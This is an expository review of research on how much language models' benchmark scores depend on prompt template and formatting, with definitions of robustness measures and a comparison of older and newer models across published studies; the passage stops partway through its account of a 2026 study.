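# Do newer language models depend less on the prompt template than older ones?

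## What template dependence is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and continues it to produce a reply. In most applications and nearly all tests, much of the prompt stays the same from one query to the next. This fixed part, called the prompt template, may include an instruction, a label such as "Question:", a way of listing the options, and a request for the answer in a certain form. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, define a prompt template as a string with placeholders for the inputs.

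Template dependence is the change in a model's answers or scores when the prompt template changes but the task stays the same. Two people who write a template for the same task will rarely write the same one. Ideally a model would give the same answers under both, but often it does not. To compare old and new models, researchers must decide which prompt changes count, how to mark the replies, and which number to compute from the marks.

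### One question, three templates

Template 1:

```
Select the correct answer.
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

Template 2, with a new layout:

```
Select the correct answer.
QUESTION:: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A) Venus
B) Mercury
C) Mars
D) Earth
ANSWER::
```

Template 3, with new instruction wording and a new answer format:

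```
Look through the options and choose the one that fits best.
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
1. Venus
2. Mercury
3. Mars
4. Earth
Reply in the form 'My choice is [number]'.
```

Template 2 keeps the words of template 1 and changes only the capitals, colons and option markers, which makes it a pure format change. The five templates in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) differ by edits of the same size. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) gave the strictest definition of such a change in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a small grammar in which a field consists of a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (": ") and a slot for the text. The grammar lets separators, spacing, casing and option numbering vary, but it doesn't allow replacing a descriptor with a synonym. On one of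 their tasks, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

Template 3 both paraphrases the instruction and changes the correct reply from "B" to "My choice is 2". The twelve multiple-choice templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) vary the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of reply together. This is closer to how templates differ in practice, but a difference in score between two of them cannot be traced to one cause.

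### Other changes that share the name

The usual term in the literature is "prompt sensitivity", which covers much more than templates. The overview in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) treats formatting, simulated user errors and paraphrases as separate things to measure, but many individual papers distinguish them less carefully.

Typos alter the variable part of the prompt and leave the template unchanged. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, put spelling errors into one, two, four or eight word pieces of each question. Rewording a question also leaves the template unchanged, but it can unintentionally change the meaning. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, give an example in which a Llama 3.1 model correctly named the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, but failed when "city" was replaced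 with "geographical location". The second question is vaguer, so the wording may be partly to blame. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, ran nearly the reverse of a template experiment. They held the prompt fixed, changed the input text, and called the resulting change in predictions "sensitivity".

Some prompt edits change the task itself. A worked example adds information, and "Let's think step by step" is an instruction to follow a different procedure. If accuracy then rises, the extra help may be the reason. Sclar and colleagues therefore kept the choice and order of worked examples fixed.

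Pooling these changes can hide the result. Chatterjee and colleagues took a reply that a model had given to one version of a prompt and measured how much the log-probability of that reply moved, per token, under another version. For Llama-2-7B-chat their index came out as follows (higher means more sensitive):

| Change to the prompt | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | Alpaca (open-ended requests) |
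|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 0.082 | 0.246 |
| Template | 0.809 | 0.164 |
| Reworded question | 0.135 | 0.660 |
| Equal mixture of all three | 0.444 | 0.500 |

The two mixture figures are similar, but the order of the task types within them has reversed. The template now matters most for multiple-choice questions and least for open requests.

### From a reply to a mark

Accuracy presupposes a method of marking, and there are three common ones.

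Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer option as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. The model doesn't have to write a reply, but the scorer needs access to its probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold. For that reason, Sclar and colleagues had to score GPT-3.5 another way.

In rule-based answer extraction, a program looks for the answer in an expected place or pattern in the model's written reply. For instance, it may check whether the reply starts with the correct option, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. A correct answer in a form the rule does not cover gets no credit. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) therefore uses two ranges across prompt layouts, one for accuracy and one for the share of replies that the program can parse.

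An LLM judge is a second language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer. Hua and colleagues instructed theirs to consider only the final answer and ignore any explanation. Using a different scoring method can change the measured template dependence a great deal, even with the same model and questions.

The kind of model also matters when comparing older and newer models. Developers train a base model only to continue text. They train an instruction-tuned model further to follow instructions, and a reasoning model to work through a problem before it answers. Comparing models of the same kind better isolates the effect of age, because an old base model and a new instruction-tuned one differ in both age and training.

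### The measures

Suppose a test has $N$ questions and $n$ templates. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$, and 0 if it does not. The accuracy under template $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_{ij}$$

The spread, which Sclar and colleagues introduced, is the best accuracy minus the worst, in percentage points:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i A_i - \min_i A_i$$

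The spread is the gap between the scores on the best and worst templates, so testing more templates can widen it but not narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. A spread over 10 templates therefore isn't comparable to one over 300.

The standard deviation uses every template. With $\bar{A}$ as the mean accuracy,

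$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i-\bar{A})^2}$$

If eleven of twelve templates score 80% and one scores 60%, the spread is 20 points and the standard deviation is about 5.5. If six score 80% and six score 60%, the spread is still 20, but the standard deviation is 10.

Worst-template accuracy is simply $\min_i A_i$, the figure for someone unlucky in their choice of template. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, use a similar name for something harsher. They wrote ten paraphrases of each user request, took the worst result for each request separately, and then averaged. In the notation above, and with quality scores allowed in place of right and wrong, that is

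$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\min_i c_{ij}$$

"On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models" reports that Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo is 9.4% with the worst paraphrase of each request and 54.9% with the best. The 45-point gap is not a spread in the sense used here, because each request has its own paraphrases and no single template produced either number.

All these measures except Cao's start from averages over the whole test. The item-flip rate looks at single questions. Between templates $a$ and $b$ it is the share of questions whose mark changes:

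$$F_{ab} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lvert c_{aj}-c_{bj}\rvert$$

With more than two templates, one can average $F_{ab}$ over all pairs. On tests with a correct answer, this average is the PromptSensiScore from *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *ProSA* generally regards a value below 0.1 as high robustness.

Suppose two templates each score 80 out of 100. If the model gets the same 80 questions right with both, no questions flip. If the two sets of 20 errors do not overlap, 20 questions go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, so 40 flip. That is the maximum, because each flipped question accounts for one of the 40 errors. The spread is zero in both cases. Worst-template accuracy is also 80% in both, but the per-question version of it used by Cao and colleagues falls from 80% in the first case to 60% in the second, where the model gets only 60 questions right with both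 templates.

Changes in individual answers can nearly cancel out, leaving accuracy almost the same. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this in models compressed by storing the weights at lower precision. When they compared the compressed models with the originals, accuracy had usually changed by 2% or less, yet up to 13.6% of answers had flipped.

Their explanation is that wrong answers are less stable. When a model gets a question wrong, the probabilities of its top two options tend to be closer, so a small disturbance more easily reverses their order. In one compressed version of Llama-2-70B-chat, 13.2% of the originally wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. There were fewer wrong answers than right ones, but a larger share of them changed, and enough became correct to offset the losses. Changing the template is a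 different sort of disturbance from compression, but Zhuo and colleagues found that models are also steadier across templates where they are more confident, which fits the same explanation.

Hua and colleagues tested Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using twelve templates. When an LLM judged the answers, accuracy had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point across the templates. Human markers also graded the answers to 50 of the questions. The grade was the same under all twelve templates for 43 questions and changed at least once for the other seven.

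The item-flip rate has a blind spot of its own. A model that gives a different wrong answer under every template never flips, although Chatterjee and colleagues would call it highly sensitive. Dutta and colleagues left such changes out on purpose, partly because users may care less about them, and reckoned that counting them on multiple-choice tests would raise their figures by another 20% to 40%. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, avoid the problem by ignoring correctness. They collect the model's answers to one item under many rewordings and compute

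$$S = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y=1}^{C} p(y)\ln p(y)$$

where $C$ is the number of possible answers and $p(y)$ the average probability of answer $y$ over the rewordings. The result is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it spreads its answers evenly. Nobody needs to know the correct answer, which is convenient for a company with thousands of unlabelled cases. The drawback is that a model that is always wrong in the same way scores a perfect 0.

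Answers can also change when the prompt stays the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes repeatability, tested by running the same template again, from robustness, tested by changing the wording or the order of the options. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), closed models changed their answers about as often when the same prompt was repeated as when the options were reshuffled. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the identical prompt was also repeated.

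Ranking correlation concerns a group of models. Rank $K$ models by accuracy under one template and again under another, and let $d_k$ be the number of places by which model $k$ moves. Without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{k} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

Spearman's coefficient equals 1 when two templates rank the models in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. Hua and colleagues average it over all pairs of templates. Mizrahi and colleagues use the related Kendall's W, which measures the agreement of all templates at once on a scale from 0 to 1. Spearman's coefficient changes in large steps when there are few models. If two otherwise identical rankings differ by a swap of two neighbours, it falls to 0.8 with four models but only to 0.96 with seven.

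### What "more robust" can mean

The claim that newer models are more robust to the template can mean that their average accuracy varies less between templates, that fewer of their individual answers change, or that the template has less effect on how models rank. Changed answers matter most to people who run a system on individual cases, such as loan applications or support tickets. Someone choosing between models from a published table needs rankings that stay the same across templates.

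Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. A new model could have half the spread of its predecessor and still flip just as many answers, if the gains and losses cancel out. Rankings may not follow either measure. If a clumsy template lowers every model's score by five points, each model has a spread of five points but the ranking stays the same. If several new models score within a point of one another, one-point swings can reorder them, even though each is steadier than any earlier model.

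## How far earlier models depended on the template

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) cites two papers from that period on how the presentation of the examples affects results. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that the format has a large effect, and *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2022) showed that the order of the examples does too. An order that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another, even within the same family.

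Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction. As *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* describes it, the method involves giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", measuring how far its predictions lean towards particular answers, and adjusting later predictions to cancel that lean. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2022) studied models that work from a written instruction instead of labelled examples.

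Most of the figures that people still quote are slightly more recent. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, which described the problem in July 2026, took its main numbers from papers published in 2023 and 2024.

### Changes of format alone

Sclar and colleagues studied how much accuracy a well-meaning user could lose through the choice of prompt format. Their grammar can generate hundreds of equivalent formats for a task, and testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 model calls. Their program, FormatSpread, estimates the spread in accuracy across formats with far fewer.

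It uses a method called Thompson sampling. For each format $i$, the program keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy. After $N_i$ questions and $S_i$ correct answers, this is

$$\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\; \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ encode a starting guess, based on the accuracy of the task's original format. In each round the program draws one random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a fresh batch of questions, and updates that format's counts. Promising formats get most of the testing. A format with few tests has a wide distribution, so it still gets an occasional turn. Halfway through the budget the program starts looking for the worst format instead, and it keeps the counts it already has. With about 51,000 calls the estimate came within one point of the true spread over 320 formats,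 against four points when the calls were divided evenly.

In their main experiment, Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten random formats for each task. The prompts included one or five worked examples, and answers were scored by log-likelihood. The median spread across formats was 7.5 points. The 76-point spread that made the paper famous was the maximum, found with LLaMA-2-13B.

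It isn't even the largest number in the paper. Sclar and colleagues also ran 320 formats per task on two more expensive models:

| Spread over 320 formats, in points | LLaMA-2-70B, one example | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median task | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| Top quarter of tasks, at least | 29.2 | 14.8 |
| Maximum | 87.6 | 56.2 |

The two columns are not quite comparable, because the GPT-3.5 scores come from rule-based answer extraction. On the other models, this method gave larger spreads (medians between 12 and 28 points) than log-likelihood scoring. The scoring method therefore probably does not explain GPT-3.5's smaller typical spread.

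In one extreme case, a task with four stereotype categories as labels, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would get about 25%, far more than the version with colons. Most edits had much smaller effects. When Sclar and colleagues changed a single element of a format, accuracy moved by five points or more in 11% of cases under log-likelihood scoring. Across 500 formats, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy had a standard deviation of about four points on the median task.

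Nobody could have predicted from a general rule which formats would do badly. Considered individually, the separator after a label and the numbering style had the most influence, and capitalization had almost none. Sclar and colleagues also looked at chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last. Accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both in about a third of the chains, which is what a random order would give. Improving a format by small steps is therefore unlikely to work.

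They then tested whether the problem went away with larger models (LLaMA-2-7B against 13B and 70B), more worked examples (five against one) or instruction tuning (Falcon-7B against Falcon-7B-Instruct). A considerable spread remained each time, though each change may still have had some effect. In every LLaMA-2 setting of the main experiment, the spread was at least 15 points on a fifth of the tasks.

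A format that helped one model was only slightly more likely than not to help another. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of cases and on Falcon-7B in 56%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the figure was only 61%.

The choice of format can change which of two models scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points under a different format. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant.

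### Reworded instructions

Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the instruction for each task many times, and an annotator removed the faulty versions. That left about 240 paraphrases per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple word puzzles such as writing a word without a given letter, and about 175 per task for BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

The main test covered 16 open instruction-tuned models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It used 100 questions per paraphrase, producing roughly 6.5 million scored answers. LMENTRY's own script scored the puzzles, and a program checked the other answers for an exact match. Another 14 tasks with human-written paraphrases and a small test of four OpenAI models bring the totals to 39 tasks and 20 models.

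The paper's best-known result concerns how well model rankings agreed across templates. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings are identical, ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard, with a median of 0.71 across all 25 values. Rankings typically agreed in part, and the level of agreement depended a good deal on the benchmark. One reason may be that on BIG-bench Hard, where the models struggled, Mizrahi and colleagues tested only the 11 largest models and added an example of the expected answer format to every template.

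On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two paraphrases produced model rankings that disagreed more than they agreed. On one task, the model T0pp came first under one wording and ninth under another. These are worst cases from many possible pairs, since 175 paraphrases make about 15,000 pairs and 240 make almost 29,000. A benchmark designer who picks two wordings at random should expect a smaller difference in rankings.

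The effects on accuracy could be just as erratic. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B both reached 74% with their best template, but averaged 17% and 15% across all templates. For these two models, a published score from one well-chosen template would have been far higher than most users would have seen.

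OpenAI's models also depended on the template. When asked which of two words is longer, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4% if the words had no quotation marks around them and 70% if they did. That is a selected example, and a comparison of the benchmark's original instructions with the paraphrases is more typical. Across the four OpenAI models, the original instructions beat the estimated average for the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest of the four, they scored 21 points higher on average.

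### Templates around worked examples

Voronov and colleagues tested 21 open models, 19 of them base models, with few-shot prompts on four text classification datasets. Their templates varied the separators and the labels around the input and the answer, giving 168 or 216 possible combinations depending on the dataset. They drew ten templates at random for each of three sets of worked examples and used log-likelihood scoring.

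Their headline figure, also a maximum, is a standard deviation of 35% of the mean score, even in the largest models. On SST-2, where the model marks film reviews as positive or negative, Llama 2 70B averaged 83% with two worked examples, with a standard deviation of 14 points. On DBPedia, where it sorts encyclopedia entries into categories, it averaged 60% with four examples, with a standard deviation of only 5 points. Both standard deviations pool results from the ten templates and the three sets of examples, so the template isn't responsible for all of the variation.

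The evidence on whether good templates transfer between models is cleaner, because the worked examples stayed fixed in that comparison. Voronov and colleagues ran 30 templates on each base model and listed the ten best. For each pair of models, they divided the number of templates on both lists by the number on either list. Few pairs scored above 0.5, which requires seven shared templates. Two random lists would typically share three or four. The answer label "It was ..." was the best one for Llama 2 70B and among the worst for Falcon 40B.

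They also tested Zhao and colleagues' correction. It often produced the highest average accuracy, but its results varied more with the template than those of a rival method, which scores how probable the input is given each label. Earlier papers could not have revealed this. Voronov and colleagues collected the templates behind four published methods and found that no two methods had used the same ones, although some of the papers compared their results directly. Part of a reported gain could therefore have come from a favorable template.

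Averaging the label probabilities over five templates raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy on SST-2 from 83% to 95% and cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 1, but it took five times as much computation.

### Reworded requests

Cao and colleagues tested whole requests instead of a fixed template, because real users type whole requests. GPT-4 drafted ten paraphrases of each request, which the researchers corrected by hand, giving eleven phrasings with the original. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each reply by how likely it was to beat GPT-4 Turbo's own reply. One request asked whether an email with the subject "Dermatologists don't like her!" was spam. Llama-2-7B-chat answered that it was likely spam under the original phrasing but not spam under a paraphrase, and its score fell from 0.99 to almost zero.

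The well-known gap of 45.48 points for Llama-2-70B-chat, with 9.38% at its low end, is the gap between the best and worst phrasings of each request, averaged across requests. It is therefore neither a maximum nor a typical difference. The same paper gives a figure closer to ordinary use, an average gap of 16.3 points between two phrasings of one request. The average gap rose to 33.6 points with five phrasings and 45.5 with all eleven.

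The gap between the best and worst of eleven replies was larger for Gemma-1.1-7b-it, at 53.7 points, than for Llama-2-70B-chat. It was 34.4 points for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and smallest, at 32.2, for Gemma-1.1-2b-it, which had the lowest average score of the seven models and so had less room to drop. Cao and colleagues gave no error bars, and some of the gap may be noise.

Bad phrasings were rarely bad for every model. The three Llama models had the same worst phrasing on 2% of requests, compared with just under 1% expected by chance. The two Gemma models had the same worst phrasing on 13%, compared with 9% by chance. Models also could not reliably tell good phrasings from bad ones. When shown the best and worst phrasing of a request and asked which would help it answer better, Llama-2-70B-chat chose correctly 59% of the time and ChatGPT 51%.

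### What the baseline is made of

| Study | Open models (parameters) | Closed models | Worked examples in the prompt | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | GPT-3.5 | One or five | Mainly log-likelihood |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | 80 million to 15 billion | Four OpenAI models, small test | None, or one to show the answer format | Script or exact match |
| Voronov and colleagues | 1 to 70 billion | None | None, two or four | Log-likelihood |
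| Cao and colleagues | 2 to 70 billion | GPT-3.5 | None | LLM judge, by comparison with another reply |

Most of these models were small even for their time. Two thirds of the models in Voronov and colleagues' study had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and Mizrahi and colleagues' main test included no model above 15 billion. Much of the evidence also comes from base models tested on few-shot classification, where a program or a comparison of probabilities determined the answer. Only Cao and colleagues used an LLM judge, and their prompts had no fixed template.

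The four studies include almost none of the best commercial models of the period. Mizrahi and colleagues left closed models out of their main test, partly because running all of it on GPT-4 would have cost thousands of dollars and partly because providers reportedly altered prompts behind the scenes. The studies used GPT-4 to write paraphrases and judge other models' replies, but none measured how much GPT-4's own answers depended on the template.

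## Older and newer models tested on the same prompts

The early studies differ in prompts, tasks and scoring, so comparing their results with a later paper's is not a reliable way to tell whether models have improved. Five studies from 2023 to 2026 made a better comparison by giving older and newer models the same prompts. Some compared successive versions of a model. Others compared a small or cheap model with a stronger one available at about the same time, which is weaker evidence about age. The newest commercial models in the five studies are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from the second half of 2025. None of the studies covers a model released since mid-2026.

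### OpenAI's models up to GPT-4

In *GPT-Fathom*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, along with Meta's Llama models, on more than twenty benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, they ran seven models with two templates. One template put "Answer:" after an unlabelled question, and the other labelled the question "Q:" and the answer "A:". The worked examples had the same layout as the question, and a program extracted the answer from each written reply.

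| Model | TriviaQA, "Answer:" | TriviaQA, "Q:" and "A:" | Gap | MMLU, "Answer:" | MMLU, "Q:" and "A:" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 0.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 1.0 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 1.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 0.9 | 65.3 | 65.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | 77.8 | 83.2 | 5.4 | 67.7 | 66.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92.0 | 92.3 | 0.3 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 1.7 |
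| LLaMA-65B | 75.4 | 73.4 | 2.0 | 60.1 | 55.7 | 4.4 |
| Llama 2-70B | 74.0 | 55.5 | 18.5 | 67.8 | 64.8 | 3.0 |

Zheng and colleagues highlighted Llama 2-70B, whose score fell from 74.0% to 55.5% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, while GPT-4's hardly changed. They concluded that the open models depended more on the template, which is mostly right on these two benchmarks. But the gaps were not smaller in newer models. Llama 2-70B was the newest of the seven models. The model with the smallest gaps was code-davinci-002, which was the oldest OpenAI model tested, since text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were built on it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which came later, had a larger gap than any of those three on both benchmarks. On MMLU, GPT-4 had the largest gap of any OpenAI model, at 1.7 points.

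The comparison also used only two templates, so a model with a gap of 0.3 points may be robust or may just happen to do well on both. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their program could miss correct answers from models that follow instructions poorly, so some of Llama 2's 18.5-point drop may come from correct answers that the program missed.

Their main results also show that scores can fall sharply when the model changes and the template stays the same. On DROP, a reading test, they gave three versions of GPT-4 the same kind of prompt with three worked examples. The March 2023 version scored 78.9, the June version 74.4, and the November preview of GPT-4 Turbo 45.3. Because they used only one template, we can't tell whether the newer model was worse at reading or answered in a way that didn't suit the old prompt and scoring rule.

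### Plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON

A year later, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) tested larger format changes in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* They wrote each prompt in plain text, Markdown, and two notations for structured data, YAML and JSON. The versions differed only in structure and syntax, and each contained the same five parts: a persona, the instructions, examples, a description of the required output, and the user's request.

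They tested two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and two of GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 versions differed mainly in how much text they could take in, and their results were nearly the same, so the table below includes only one. Each cell has the scores for the worst and best format, with the difference in brackets. The scoring rule varies by task.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | GPT-4-32k, June 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 |
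|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.0 to 59.7 (9.7) | 77.8 to 81.3 (3.5) | 73.9 to 81.2 (7.3) |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 40.2 to 59.8 (19.6) | 21.95 to 76.2 (54.3) | 82.9 to 86.6 (3.7) |
| NER Finance (finding names in financial text) | 24.6 to 37.2 (12.6) | 47.2 to 53.2 (6.0) | 49.3 to 53.8 (4.5) |
| CodeXGLUE, Java to C# | 66.5 to 78.4 (11.9) | 67.2 to 74.2 (7.0) | 68.2 to 77.0 (8.8) |
| CodeXGLUE, C# to Java | 68.8 to 77.5 (8.7) | 67.9 to 75.0 (7.1) | 68.1 to 83.1 (15.0) |
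| HumanEval-X (translating code) | 63.0 to 69.8 (6.8) | 65.0 to 72.3 (7.3) | 63.9 to 72.4 (8.5) |
| FIND (working out a function) | 5.2 to 15.9 (10.7) | 17.4 to 21.9 (4.5) | 20.1 to 20.7 (0.6) |

He and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 is more robust than GPT-3.5 and that GPT-4 Turbo is the most resilient. The first claim holds on five of the seven tasks, where both GPT-4 models had a smaller difference between best and worst format than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The median difference was 10.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 7 for each GPT-4 model. But the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-32k models in the table both date from June 2023, so the comparison between them is between model tiers rather than between an older and a newer model.

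The two GPT-4 columns compare an older model with a newer one, with mixed results. GPT-4 Turbo had a smaller difference between templates than GPT-4-32k on three tasks and a larger one on four. Its reputation for resilience comes largely from HumanEval, where GPT-4-32k scored 76.2 with plain text and 21.95 with JSON. HumanEval runs the returned code against tests, so the JSON prompt could have lowered the score this much if it led the model to wrap its code in something that would not run. He et al. gave no explanation in their discussion. GPT-4 Turbo did not have this problem, and its HumanEval difference was the only one in the table that wasn't statistically significant.

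The best format also changed from one model to the next. On MMLU, JSON was the best of the four formats for GPT-3.5 and the worst for both GPT-4 models. He and colleagues measured how much the models' lists of top formats overlapped, using the same measure as Voronov and colleagues, where 1 means identical lists. The overlap was often below 0.2 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and above 0.7 between the two versions of GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, JSON worked best for GPT-3.5, with a score of 59.8. A developer who kept that prompt when moving to GPT-4-32k would have seen the score drop to 21.95.

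He and colleagues also measured how often a model gave identical responses to the same question under two formats. On MMLU, responses matched less than half the time for GPT-3.5 and more than half the time for GPT-4. The lowest figure was 16%, for GPT-3.5 with Markdown and JSON. Two programs guessing at random among four options would agree 25% of the time, so the measure probably also counted differences in wording. GPT-4 was more consistent on this measure, but the results don't show how often either model changed its chosen option.

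### Punctuation and separators

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) returned to the small format changes that Sclar and colleagues had studied. They mostly tested open models with up to 9 billion parameters, but also ran GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten classification and multiple-choice tasks. Every prompt contained two worked examples. The figures below are averages over the ten tasks.

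| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation across formats | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 5.2 points | 16.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 5.8 points | 19.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 74.1% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 1.0 points | 3.2 points |

GPT-4.1 was barely more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, yet its spread was about a sixth as large. Its steadiness therefore can't be a side effect of scores near 100%, the usual objection to such comparisons. Seleznyov and colleagues attributed the difference to scale. All four models were released within about a year of each other, so this is another comparison of tiers, but it is the clearest evidence so far that the best models of 2025 depended little on format. On individual tasks, however, their spread still reached 8 to 10 points.

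To reduce what remained, Seleznyov and colleagues adapted the averaging method of Voronov and colleagues, known as a template ensemble. For a question $x$ in $n$ formats $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the original method chooses the answer $y$ with the highest average probability:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(y \mid x, f_i)$$

Averaging a model's probabilities across prompt formats takes extra computation and requires access to those probabilities. One bad format can also outweigh several good ones. Suppose option A has probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 under three formats, and option B has the remaining probability. A's average is 0.43, so averaging selects B, although A was the likelier answer under two of the three formats. This effect lowered accuracy on the small open models.

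Majority voting avoids both drawbacks. The model answers once under each format, and the most frequent answer wins. In the example, A wins by two votes to one. Voting cut the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, and accuracy stayed almost the same. It reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task.

Seleznyov and colleagues tried other remedies on eight small models. Batch calibration was the most successful. It averages a model's log-probabilities for each answer over many questions, then subtracts that average to cancel any general bias towards one answer. This significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models, compared with four for template ensembles. However, the method relies on the correct answers being fairly evenly distributed, and it lost more accuracy than the other methods when 90% of the questions had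 the same correct label. Light additional training on prompts in many formats reduced the spread on only one model.

A few weeks later, *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported results that seem to contradict the good figures for GPT-4.1. Su, Zhang and colleagues changed only the character that separates one worked example from the next, trying 30 characters, including commas, question marks and hash signs. The spread in MMLU scores was 29.4 points for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. They could rank any of the three models first by choosing the right separator.

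The spread was no smaller for the stronger models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it was 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 40 for the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o had a spread of 45.63 points on MMLU, the largest Su and colleagues gave for that benchmark.

GPT-4o's standard deviation of 8.80 points across the 30 separators depends heavily on one character, the question mark. The model's accuracy averaged 69.30%, but was 78.59% with "@" and 32.97% with "?". These numbers imply that the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be a little under 6 points, which is still several times the 1.0 point that Seleznyov and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1.

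The difference may have several causes. Su and colleagues tested three times as many variants, which tends to widen a spread, and many of their separators are ones few people would choose. A question mark between examples could also blur where one ends and the next begins, unlike a change to spacing or capitalization within an example. GPT-4.1 is also about a year newer than GPT-4o, but none of these studies ran both on the same prompts, so the difference can't be attributed to age. The safest reading is that a strong model may cope well with ordinary variation in layout and still fail badly on an odd choice. Su and colleagues found that a line break or an exclamation mark generally worked well as a separator, and that telling the model in the prompt which separator to expect raised Qwen2.5-7B-instruct's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

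### Typos, padding and paraphrases on the models of 2025

The broadest comparison came in 2026. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on the same altered prompts. They published the work in March and revised it in October. They concluded that frontier models, the most capable ones available, depend on the prompt in a way "qualitatively similar" to smaller open models. Their alterations fall into four classes:

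- Word-level changes damage the text of the question. They include typos, missing function words, merged or split words, and extra spaces.
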